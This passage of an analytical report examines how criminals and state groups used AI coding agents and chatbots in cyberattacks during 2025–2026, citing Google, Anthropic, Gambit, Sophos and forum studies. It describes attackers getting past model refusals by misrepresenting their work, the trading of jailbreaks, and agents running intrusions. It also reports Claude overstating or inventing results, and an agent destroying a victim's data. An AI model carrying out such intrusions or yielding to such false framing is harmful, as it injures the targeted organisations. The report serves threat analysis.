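This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google's analysts also point to the kind of flaw it was. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring two-factor authentication. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they would tend to miss such a contradiction. A language model can detect it by working out what the developer meant the code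 to do. A model could therefore plausibly have found the flaw, but so could a careful human reviewer. The attackers' conversations with the model would probably show who found it, but Google would not have had those if the attackers used another company's service.

Some coverage also implied more certainty than Google did about whether the attack was stopped. Google wrote that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use", while The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* said that Google had stopped the attack before it started. Google worked with the tool's vendor to disrupt the plan, and Google's report mentions no victims. The case therefore shows that criminals had a working zero-day that AI had probably helped them build, but not that they used it to break into anything.

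### From assistance to automation

By February 2026, Google's analysts had seen criminals advertise AI agents but had no evidence of anyone using them in attacks. Three months later, the analysts reported that a suspected Chinese group had used agents to look for weaknesses in a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, and to check which weaknesses were real. A North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google's analysts thought this would be impractical without AI. It is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift, because the group was doing familiar work on a much larger scale.

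The September report covered the second quarter of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes two of its cases. A Chinese-linked group tried to use Gemini to build an automated penetration-testing system. A financially motivated attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. That time doesn't include the attacker's earlier break-in to an organisation's cloud systems.

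Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that this changed within a quarter. Google found a system called exploit_agent, connected to several models, on a server that an attacker had left exposed. Whenever the makers of popular web applications announced a security fix, the system compared the code before and after the fix to locate the flaw. It then wrote and ran an exploit, which could succeed against anyone who had not yet installed the fix.

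The system located the flaws from the developers' fixes, so it did not need to find a zero-day. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws. Comments on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not link the operator to a government.

The exploit_agent case is strong evidence that an attacker had deployed an autonomous system, but it is less clear how often the system worked or how many organisations it got into. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attacker had automated every step from finding the flaw to exploiting it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The same server held data stolen from victims, but some of it may have been stolen using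 other scripts on the server, which guessed passwords and planted backdoors. The system was also labelled a "pilot" in its configuration file.

"No human in the loop" also describes only part of the operation. Somebody set up the server, supplied the access keys and presumably planned to use the stolen data. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company placed the current threat at "Stage 5" on its scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator remains involved.

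Other attackers used ready-made agents for particular steps of an intrusion, including one against the American aerospace sector. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's analysts as saying that these tools "trade stealth for velocity", since they leave behind traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. Google has also seen many AI-written exploits that don't work. The attackers' methods are old, mainly stolen passwords and unpatched software, but Google is worried about how quickly attackers can now apply them to many targets. A company that takes two weeks to install a fix is at greater risk than it was a year ago, even if the attacker is no more ingenious.

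Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an advantage in long, targeted operations. He expects smaller criminal groups to gain because AI does work they might otherwise have had to hire a specialist to do. Exploit_agent fits this description fairly well, but Google's cases can't show how many such groups have benefited. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said in September that "we can assume" all threat actors now use AI and have gained from it, which is perhaps a reasonable assumption.

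### What Google can see

According to CyberInsider, Google's analysts draw on Mandiant's investigations, their own tracking of attackers, and detections on Google's platforms. Like Anthropic, they usually need evidence from outside the model's records to learn what an attacker did with its answers.

The cases in the February report differ widely in how much evidence links Gemini use to real attacks, a difference that a simple count of misuse would hide. One group used Gemini to look for the email addresses and account details of particular people, and Google soon afterwards saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts. This links Gemini use to a real attack, but the report does not say whether anybody fell for the messages. A Chinese group collected information on people in Pakistan and later attacked similar targets there, but Google saw no direct link between the research and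 the attacks. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week for code and research. Gemini refused its attempts to create things that broke Google's rules but continued to help with its other work.

Google knows much less about attackers who use other companies' models or run their own. It can study the malware they leave behind, as it did with the zero-day, or find a server they left unsecured. Exploit_agent, found on such a server, was connected to both commercial and locally run models, so an AI company that cancelled the system's keys might only have slowed it down.

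Google sells protection against the attacks it reports. Its post announcing the November findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes its AI Threat Defense product. The cases are specific enough to take seriously, but the title overstates what they show. Hultquist was more restrained at the time, saying the attacks did not rely on "groundbreaking methods".

The February and May reports give no figures for how many accounts Google closed or how many of the attackers returned. Google has as much difficulty as Anthropic in tracking attackers who switched to another provider, though it may learn of them again when a victim hires Mandiant, its incident-response firm.

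## Intrusions carried out with AI coding agents

Attackers had been using AI to carry out long stretches of their intrusions for more than a year before Google found exploit_agent. In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations, and a Chinese state-sponsored group used it for espionage. In the spring of 2026 a ransomware crew called Aur0ra used Cursor, another coding tool, in a similar way. In all three cases AI did much of the work inside victims' networks, while people directed it and made the most consequential decisions. By September 2026 at least one criminal was supervising the AI much less closely.

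### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's investigators identified the first case in June 2025 and reported it that August. They called it "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means programming by telling an AI what you want. The attacker used Claude Code against 17 organisations, including government bodies and religious institutions. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* lists the stages that involved AI: reconnaissance, stealing passwords, getting into networks, analysing the stolen data and writing the ransom notes.

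That covers most of an attack, but according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the intrusions began from already compromised VPNs, the connections that employees use to reach their company's network from outside. Anthropic also says that people remained "very much in the loop" and directed the work, so the agent served as a fast and versatile assistant. The attacker attacked 17 organisations, but the number that paid may be much lower.

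### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation that needed much less direction. It named the group responsible GTG-1002 and concluded with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese state-sponsored, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

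Each attack started with a person naming a target. Claude Code then surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude explored the network and collected passwords, but a person had to authorise using them to move further. Claude worked out which passwords opened which systems, searched the databases it reached and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. A person then decided what to take. Claude kept written records throughout, so the operators could stop for a few days and resume where they left off.

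In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring what lay behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Even if every hour of Claude's work on the first task took ten minutes of a person's time, one operator could supervise six such tasks at once. A small team could therefore pursue 30 targets in parallel, which would ordinarily take a large team.

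The best-known figure from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which at times arrived several per second, faster than anyone could type. It isn't clear whether the estimate counts building the software that split each attack into tasks and passed results between sessions. The estimate also doesn't measure AI's share of the important decisions. If an agent tests 99 passwords and a person decides whether to use the one that works, AI has performed 99 percent of the actions, but the person could still have called off the attack.

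Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally made up results. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its supposedly important discoveries were public information. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, and it calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such careful validation is hard to reconcile with the examples, in which a person approved hours of work within minutes. Either the approvals were cursory, or the operators did much of their checking at some other point and saved less labour than the examples suggest.

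The low success rate is another reason for doubt. If "a handful" means about five, the group failed against five of every six targets, and a skilled human team might have done better by concentrating on fewer. But there is no comparable figure for a human-run campaign against similar targets, many of which were presumably well defended. Anthropic also counted only the intrusions it could confirm. And a low success rate matters less to an attacker when each attempt takes only a few minutes of a person's attention.

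### Ordinary techniques and a maximum risk score

Guru and colleagues scored this campaign at 100 despite its unremarkable count of 30 techniques, which fell under 13 of the 14 tactics. The count looks unremarkable because the group used ordinary tools. Anthropic found that the operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source network scanners, password crackers and similar programs, which penetration testers use every day. Most of the group's own software connected these programs to Claude. Logging in with a stolen password is the same ATT&CK entry whether a person does it once or an agent does it against several organisations at the same time. Any intrusion that runs from reconnaissance to theft will involve most of the tactics.

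The campaign's risk score was high because of factors that a count of techniques doesn't measure: a state sponsor with clear intentions, a capable coding agent that worked for days, and confirmed break-ins at important targets.

Checks on single requests could detect little, because the operators had misrepresented their purpose to Claude and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. The espionage may have continued anyway. Anthropic saw evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' systems, which they could have kept using without Claude.

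### Aur0ra and Cursor

Aur0ra, also written Aurora, is a ransomware group that appeared in April 2026. One or more of its Russian-speaking members used the AI agent in Cursor, a coding tool that now belongs to SpaceX. The case came to light when the security company Gambit found a server the group had left open to the internet and recovered 28 chat sessions from it, according to *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters report that draws on some of those chats. Gambit said the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much weaker than Anthropic's best models.

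Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, which quotes Gambit's study, reports that the agent started work after the operators had supplied passwords or an existing route into each network. It then looked for other machines, checked what a stolen account was allowed to do and tried to gain administrator rights. The operators sometimes told it which tool to use, but at other times gave it only a goal.

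The security company Sophos also recovered records of the crew's work with Cursor. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found agents searching shared folders, documents and backups for passwords and moving between machines with little human input. People still broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware. Sophos found that the crew at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively, then added Cursor's own model and others from xAI and Moonshot. Sophos thinks the change may have come when the crew moved from building tools to attacking companies.

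Gambit's researchers describe a less capable agent than Sophos does. They write that most commands didn't achieve their aim on the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, while others produced only a report of what the agent had tried. The two descriptions are compatible if the agent did most of the revising itself, but Gambit doesn't make clear who did. The operators did correct the agent's judgement at times. One told it to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and find a quieter method, since repeated wrong guesses can easily set off an alarm.

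Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Satter that the agent refused a handful of requests, but that the hackers almost always got past the refusals by misrepresenting the work. Account monitoring may have been harder than with GTG-1002, because the crew reached Claude through Cursor, and Anthropic may have seen Cursor as the customer. Neither company answered Reuters' questions, so it isn't known whether either noticed the crew before Gambit did.

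### How many victims, and how much time saved?

Published figures for Aur0ra's victims range from seven to 55, mainly because they measure different things. Reuters counted at least seven companies in chats dated 8 April to 21 May, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing sites. Gambit counted ten victims up to 26 May. CloudSEK (2026), a security company that studied the same server, found that the operator had compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July, and had deep access at 17. It did not count separately the ones in which AI had helped. *Aurora*, a page on the ransomware-tracking site Ransomware.live, listed 55 victims for the whole group by late October.

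Seven to ten is therefore the best available range for intrusions in which the agent took part. How much it contributed to the harm is less certain. Satter could not establish how far the agent had helped with the break-ins, or whether all of them led to theft and extortion. The clearest connection comes from Sophos, which reports that in some networks the agents gained control of the domain, the system that manages a company's accounts and computers, and that three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. CloudSEK traced a ransom payment from one of the operator's victims but does not say whether AI played a part in that attack.

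Sela gave the only estimate of the time saved. He told Reuters that the agent "probably" made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster" because it let them skip steps they would otherwise have done by hand. His company had studied the chats, so this is an informed opinion, but Reuters reports no measurement behind it and no comparison with attacks by the same people without AI.

The 50 percent figure is also a little ambiguous. It could mean that the work took half the time, or that it went 1.5 times as fast, which would cut the time by only a third. If Sela meant only the stages that the agent worked on, the saving over the whole attack was smaller. For example, if those stages normally take up half of an attack, halving them would shorten the attack by a quarter.

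### Labour, time and knowledge

Aur0ra's operator already knew how to take over a company's network, so Cursor mainly saved time. CloudSEK found the same sequence of steps in one network after another, scripts the operator had written or adapted, and exploit code for at least a dozen vulnerabilities. Cursor also supplied some knowledge. It drafted a complete plan, in Russian, for attacking a common weakness in company login systems, and it found a vulnerable machine in the German garage-door manufacturer's network and recommended a tool to use against it.

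GTG-1002 mainly gained labour from the model. Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated, and people who can build software to run many agents at once already understand basics such as network scanning. The model served as something like a large junior staff, working quickly and reading everything but sometimes making things up. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. That may be right, but this campaign is poor evidence for it because the spies who ran it were experienced and well funded.

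The extortionist of 2025 also seems to have used AI to save labour, much of it office work. Reading the files of 17 victims and writing to each of them would keep several people busy. AI may have supplied hacking knowledge as well. VPNCentral notes Anthropic's warning that AI can lower the skill barrier to sophisticated crime, but it is hard to say how far it did so here without knowing what the attacker could do alone.

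Anthropic has since made a stronger claim about skill. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One example is a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to sustain a campaign against several victims. Such cases are good evidence that one person can now do what used to take a team, but weaker evidence that attackers need less knowledge, because a lone attacker may be an expert who previously lacked help.

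### How much of an intrusion an agent can run

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, judged that models could not reliably run long attacks unaided. The evidence from 2025 supports this. GTG-1002's agents worked for hours at a time, but they stopped for approval at each major step and needed people to check their findings. Aur0ra's agent, which ran on a 2025 model, needed people to get it into the network.

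By September 2026 this judgement was out of date for at least one kind of attack. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a criminal operator whose agents had been attacking online retailers since July. Gambit recovered the operator's server and found that the operator had launched 105 attacks between 10 and 15 September and that agents had got into at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Successful break-ins usually took less than a day and often only a few hours. The operator typed only a few short instructions for each target, mostly to start an attack or suggest a next step. The stolen data included the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies.

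The table shows how the work was shared in this campaign and in the two earlier ones with the fullest records.

| Stage | GTG-1002 (2025) | Aur0ra (spring 2026) | Online retailers (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | People | The operator |
| Breaking in | AI, once a person approved | People | AI |
| Moving through the network | AI, once a person approved the use of stolen passwords | AI, under a person's direction | AI, with a few short instructions |
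| Final theft or damage | AI, once a person approved what to take | People deployed the ransomware | AI, with a few short instructions |

The $25 in the title comes from the operator's own records, which show that 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from about $3 to $79. This is the cost per attempt and covers only the use of AI models. If each of the 105 attacks had a different target and cost about the average, the cost per breached company was closer to $100, which is still far less than the wages of a person who could do the same work.

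Agents that succeed in one attack in four are not reliable in the ordinary sense, and even that figure is uncertain. The operator had deleted the records of 57 of the 105 attacks, and Gambit relied partly on the agents' own reports of success. GTG-1002's operators had learned not to trust such reports, but Sela says that Gambit checked a substantial part of them against stolen data and compromised websites and found them accurate. Low reliability matters less to a thief who can choose among hundreds of shops than to an intelligence service that wants the files of one ministry, so the old judgement may hold for longer in espionage.

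Errors can also hurt the victim more than the attacker. In one of the retail attacks, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. A competent attacker who wanted only card numbers would have had no reason to do that. A company may therefore lose its records even if nobody meant to delete them.

Anthropic's 2026 report suggests that the retail campaign was not a one-off. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password. A Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware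 until those products no longer detected it.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse, so they don't indicate what share of attackers work this way. The cases show that attackers could get this far without the strongest models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the period, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities.

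Other attackers still check what their agents do. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who approved the steps of an AI-run process and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. The agents may have been capable of more than the criminals let them do alone. Five minutes spent reading an agent's plan may prevent a mistake that would expose the whole intrusion, so an attacker might keep a person involved long after the agent could manage without one.

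## What hacking forums say about AI, 2022 to 2026

Cases like Aur0ra and the retail attacks show what some attackers can do with AI, but they don't show how most attackers use it. AI seems to have made much less difference on the open forums where less prominent criminals trade tools and advice. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied such forums from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to mid-2026. They found that people mostly used AI for spam, petty fraud and routine programming, that skilled users benefited more than novices, and that guardrails hindered novices. The study is good evidence about people who post on open forums, but much weaker evidence about professional attackers.

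### How the researchers chose what to read

The three researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, used CrimeBB, a database of posts copied from underground forums. The University of Strathclyde's *AI has yet to transform cybercrime* says they analysed 100 million posts, but that is roughly the size of the whole database. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which gave them 808,526 threads, and dropped those that began before November 2022. This left 97,895 threads, the last of them from December 2025. The researchers read 3,203 of these closely.

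Even 97,895 probably overstates how much forum users discussed AI. The search terms included "model" and "prompt", which people also use when discussing phones and command lines, and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

To follow changes over time, the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts without predefined categories. It turns each thread into a list of numbers, so that threads with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for clusters of at least ten threads. It found 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Threads that fit no cluster go into a leftover group, which held 43.7 percent of the threads from six boards that one forum had set aside for AI. The AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month. If the model missed AI threads at the same rate everywhere, the real peak could have been nearly 180, which is still small for a collection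 of this size.

The researchers chose threads for close reading in three ways. They drew 300 at random, spread over time and across forums, and another 300 at random from the topics. They selected the other 2,603 using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. The model classified whether a user was saying that AI-assisted coding or hacking had helped them overcome a barrier, had changed how they worked, or neither.

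The classifier put 106 threads in the first category and 244 in the second, but the researchers discarded these counts after reading the threads. About 80 percent of the threads it had selected were relevant to AI, but the specific label was almost always wrong. The researchers had found the classifier's results acceptable in an earlier test on 100 threads, but fewer than five of those had received either of the two most important labels. They therefore pooled all the selected threads and used them only as a reading list. As a result, the study has no count of how many people said AI had helped them do something they couldn't do before.

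The classifier was also biased towards long discussions of AI-assisted coding. The two random samples contained other, much more common uses that it hadn't selected at all. About four-fifths of the closely read threads came from the classifier, so the researchers looked mostly where they were likeliest to find criminals programming with AI. This makes their finding that there was so little of it more convincing.

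### Spam, fraud and routine code

The most common use of AI was mass-producing content to make money. People had chatbots fill websites with articles that might rank well on Google and earn advertising revenue, or write e-books to sell. This often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of copying, pasting and editing. Many of the website owners had turned to AI because their income was falling, which they blamed partly on people asking chatbots questions instead of visiting websites.

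Romance fraudsters used AI to write messages, generate pictures and clone voices. Some also complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead. Hughes and colleagues think AI was most useful for disguising automation. Social media companies look for accounts that post the same things repeatedly, and a language model can write something different for each one. The people who did this well had usually been running fake accounts for years.

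Much of this activity isn't hacking, and some of it is legal. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts, up to the end of 2025, of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. Forum users who praised AI for programming were mostly talking about their day jobs or hobbies, where it saved them from searching the web for an error message. Experienced users benefited more because they knew what to ask for and could see when the answer was wrong.

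Novices had less use for AI because the forums are already full of ready-made scripts, some for sale and some free, which are easier to use. Other people have tested those scripts, whereas a chatbot may write a program that fails for reasons a novice can't work out. Some users did post their attempts at AI-written malware, and more experienced members often made fun of them.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that, for most cybercriminals, success has always depended more on administration, logistics and business sense than on programming. Newcomers also come to the forums partly for company, and many don't want to learn hacking from a chatbot. If this is right, a model that wrote perfect malware would solve only one of a novice's problems and leave the biggest unsolved.

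These findings can be reconciled with RAND's follow-up test, in which Claude Code completed simulated attacks with no expert instructions. RAND tested what a coding agent could do, while the forum researchers looked at what people were doing with the tools they had, mostly before 2026. Novices may have been slow to try coding agents, or may have tried chatbots in 2023, been disappointed and gone back to their scripts.

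### Products sold as criminal AI

Forum users were most excited about "Dark AI", the researchers' term for services such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as unrestricted chatbots. In most posts about these services, users asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Some were delighted that a chatbot would discuss crime with them, but the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had learned much from the services or built working tools with them. People claiming to be the developers of one widely reported service admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. Interest declined from early 2024.

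Other studies of the forums reached similar conclusions. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, WormGPT accounted for 26 percent of the mentions of criminal AI products. Many of these products resold access to a mainstream model, as Xanthorox did. Buyers argued about their quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed. Sophos noted similar suspicions about ten products it reviewed in 2023. More recently, ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that most forum users would rather exploit existing models than build criminal ones.

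By spring 2026, sellers were labeling a wider range of goods as AI. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an advertisement for Cobalt Strike, an established hacking tool, that promoted a new connection to Claude. Sophos' analysts, who did not test the products they list, think such additions mostly offer convenience. From January 2026, they also saw more criminals trying to hire or work with AI specialists. This suggests that criminals wanted to use AI but many couldn't get much out of it by themselves.

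### Guardrails as friction

Hughes and colleagues report "compelling evidence" that guardrails make it harder for novices to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. They are generally critical of the AI industry, and they remark that this finding may seem odd in a critical paper. In 2023 forum users shared jailbreaks with some success. From late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some moved to open-weight models that they could run offline, where jailbreaks keep working because the developer can't patch downloaded copies. But users found these models slower and much less capable, and running them took expensive hardware.

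The researchers accept that guardrails can't stop a motivated attacker, but argue that they can make some attacks unprofitable. Somebody who wants one harmful answer can spend an evening looking for a jailbreak, but somebody whose automated scheme earns a few cents per message might have to find a new jailbreak every week and get everything working again, which could easily cost more than the scheme brings in. The researchers compare this to police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock other websites offline. New sellers replace the ones the police shut down, but the business becomes more troublesome and expensive for everyone in it.

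Their other evidence is from sellers of fake nude pictures of real women. In 2023 one seller charged a dollar a picture. Customers would have had little reason to pay if any chatbot would make such pictures on request, so the researchers infer that guardrails were keeping at least some people from making their own. They suggest tracking these prices to measure how well guardrails work. It's a good idea, although prices would also fall if computing got cheaper or more sellers arrived.

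The case for guardrails fits somewhat awkwardly with the rest of the study. If novices preferred ready-made scripts and programming wasn't their main problem, guardrails against writing malware blocked help that most of them hardly needed. Filling a website with articles doesn't require a jailbreak either. Guardrails probably made the most difference to things that forum users badly wanted and models refused to produce, such as sexual images, and may have had little effect on the number of break-ins.

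The complaints are also a biased sample. People ask for a new jailbreak when theirs stops working, but they have good reason to keep quiet about one that still works, since the developer might read the forum and block it. Forum users' poor opinion of offline models dates mostly from 2024 and 2025, when those models were weaker than they are now.

### What changed after January 2026

New versions of Claude became popular with ordinary programmers around January 2026, and cybercriminals soon started using them too, so the researchers discuss that year separately. On the less technical forums, coding with Claude went from a novelty to normal. Most users had it write the general-purpose software that any online business needs, legal or not. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Many more people than before complained that they were struggling to maintain programs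 AI had helped them write.

Wide adoption of AI doesn't seem to have made many forum users richer. They reported falling prices for software and less freelance work, and some complained that they couldn't make any money from programs they had finished with AI's help. One would expect this when a skill suddenly becomes common, since few people will pay for a program that Claude could write for them. Scammers also began selling access to Claude that they didn't have.

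Forum users also began to discuss AI agents, but mainly for routine administrative work and running fake accounts. Interest grew in phone farms, racks of mobile phones that make one person's accounts look like many people's. Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods became more elaborate. The researchers take this as a sign that AI companies were getting better at blocking jailbreaks. That is plausible, but it also means people were still finding new ones.

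The researchers narrowed their conclusion after these developments. In the abstract of the version accepted for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security in June 2026, they wrote that criminals were not widely using AI "as a skill multiplier" for cybercrime-specific programming. In the revised version, they conclude that AI has not widely lowered the skill barrier for such work, and that many criminals have coded with AI since January but only the skilled ones have done so effectively. This conclusion is consistent with AI making a competent criminal much more productive, as Cursor apparently did for Aur0ra.

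The researchers' advice has changed little. Their message to industry in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, published before the workshop, was "don't panic yet", and the revised version still advises against panic. Thomas said in the University of Strathclyde announcement that experimentation was "not yet translating into widespread, step-change capability". The researchers were more worried about companies installing poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack without much skill.

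### Two futures for cybercrime

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two possible futures. Both start from cybercrime as it works today, a collection of small businesses that buy services from one another. For example, one criminal writes the malware, another rents out infected computers, and a third launders the money.

In the first future, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (named after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*), AI agents would do most of this work, and one person could run what the researchers call a "crime-gang-in-a-box". People would still have some work to do, partly because the agents would be unreliable. Criminals would also compete more fiercely for things that AI can't supply, such as infected computers. The researchers use this scenario to decide which early signs to look for, not as a prediction.

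In the second, "Vibercrime", some criminals adopt coding assistants, but the business stays much the same. Skilled programmers manage more projects at once. More novices enter the market and sell badly made programs that they don't understand and that have security flaws.

The two overlap, because the researchers also expect Vibercrime to drastically reduce the number of people a criminal business needs. They differ mainly in whether the organisation of the whole industry changes. By that measure, the researchers see small signs of both, and they write that even "Vibercrime" may overstate the disruption so far.

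The thief whose agents attacked online retailers at a cost of about $25 per company looks like an early case of the Stand-Alone Complex. That campaign began in July 2026, about when the forum study ends, but it might not have changed the researchers' conclusion. They already knew of a few widely reported cases and didn't think these amounted to a change in the structure of cybercrime. That is a reasonable view of cybercrime as an industry, but it is less reassuring to a retailer, who can lose 100,000 customers' card details to a single thief even if the industry hasn't changed.

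### Does silence mean that attackers aren't using AI?

Hughes and colleagues saw plenty of shared advice on using AI for spam and hardly any on using it for intrusions, and much of their argument depends on that scarcity. They acknowledge that anyone can join the forums they studied, that invitation-only groups may behave differently, and that some criminals have moved to Telegram or Discord. They reply that when a technique works, somebody on the forums usually starts selling it or writing guides to it. A person who could prove that AI had made them a better hacker would gain customers and status.

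This argument is sensible, but it is weaker for AI than for most criminal tools. When forum users asked for AI programs that could browse online marketplaces, other members generally told them to use a mainstream company's product. The legal products were good enough that no criminal market for these programs developed. Similarly, if an ordinary coding agent can carry out much of an intrusion, criminals have little to sell except access to the agent. Forum users do actively trade accounts and access keys, but the advertisements don't show what the buyers do with them.

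People may also stop discussing a technique because it works. Threads about writing articles automatically were most common soon after ChatGPT came out, then steadily declined. The researchers think this may reflect successful adoption, because in the early posts they read, people reported good results and compared methods. They saw no such early success with hacking, so they had grounds to interpret the lack of discussion about it differently. They could not have distinguished the two cases from thread counts alone.

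*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on Dread, a dark web forum. The researchers searched about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities for 32 AI-related terms. Only 0.3 percent contained one, and 62 percent of those came from a single community devoted to hacking. The communities for bank fraud and money laundering had eight mentions in almost 18,000 posts and comments. There would have been about 30 if they had mentioned AI at the same rate as the general fraud communities.

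Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge, but the topic appears in only about 1 percent of posts even in the hacking community. The true share is probably higher, because their list of terms leaves out "AI" on its own. Their data also end in January 2026, just as Claude was becoming popular. They say they can't tell whether the people who carry out fraud aren't using AI, haven't started yet, or don't talk about it in semi-public places.

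Researchers can partly test whether criminals keep quiet in public, because hackers leaked the entire database of the forum nulled.io, including its private messages. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used this database, which covers January 2015 to May 2016. Of the users who started threads, 37.5 percent openly posted about something criminal at least once, and the rest kept to harmless or ambiguous subjects. Writing ambiguous posts predicted sending private messages better than writing openly criminal posts did, as one would expect if people hinted at their business in public and discussed the details in private.

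But Hoheisel and colleagues did not classify the content of the private messages, so some of the ambiguous users may only have been trading video-game accounts. The data are also ten years old. They show that many people will discuss crime on an open forum, and that others probably hold back. It would therefore be surprising if nobody posted about a profitable technique, but a low number of posts is much harder to interpret.

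Flashpoint, a security company, offers another explanation for silence on the forums in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). It says that attackers have learned to run AI on their own computers and therefore need forums less. This could be true, but Flashpoint's evidence for it is weak. The company also counted 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime in the first half of 2026, which seems inconsistent with silence, although the count includes repeated advertising on Telegram and other platforms. The same report says that criminals develop most malicious AI in closely guarded forums and chat channels, and it recommends that companies pay to have these monitored.

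Professional attackers have a simpler reason not to discuss their use of AI on forums. Aur0ra's members already had victims and a working method, so they would have gained little by describing their Cursor sessions to strangers. Logs recovered from attackers' own computers show people using AI inside real networks, a use that Hughes and colleagues found hardly anyone discussing.

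## Criminals' move to open and uncensored models

A criminal whose requests a model keeps refusing can look for another jailbreak or switch to a model that refuses less. ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (June 2026) suggests that many are switching. It found that many users of criminal forums prefer a weaker open-weight model that finishes the job to a stronger closed one that may stop halfway. The report draws on real incidents to show what attackers use AI for, but its evidence that they are changing models comes only from forum posts. Other companies' research suggests that the move has been partial and that closed models are still the usual choice for serious work.

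### Six uses of AI in real incidents

ReliaQuest found that AI played six roles in cyberattacks. Attackers used it to mass-produce phishing pages, write malicious tools faster, make their deceptions more convincing, invent identities and speed up the first stage of a break-in. In the sixth role, AI served only as bait. Within one month, ReliaQuest investigated two campaigns that tricked people into installing malware disguised as Claude software, which the attackers could have done without using AI.

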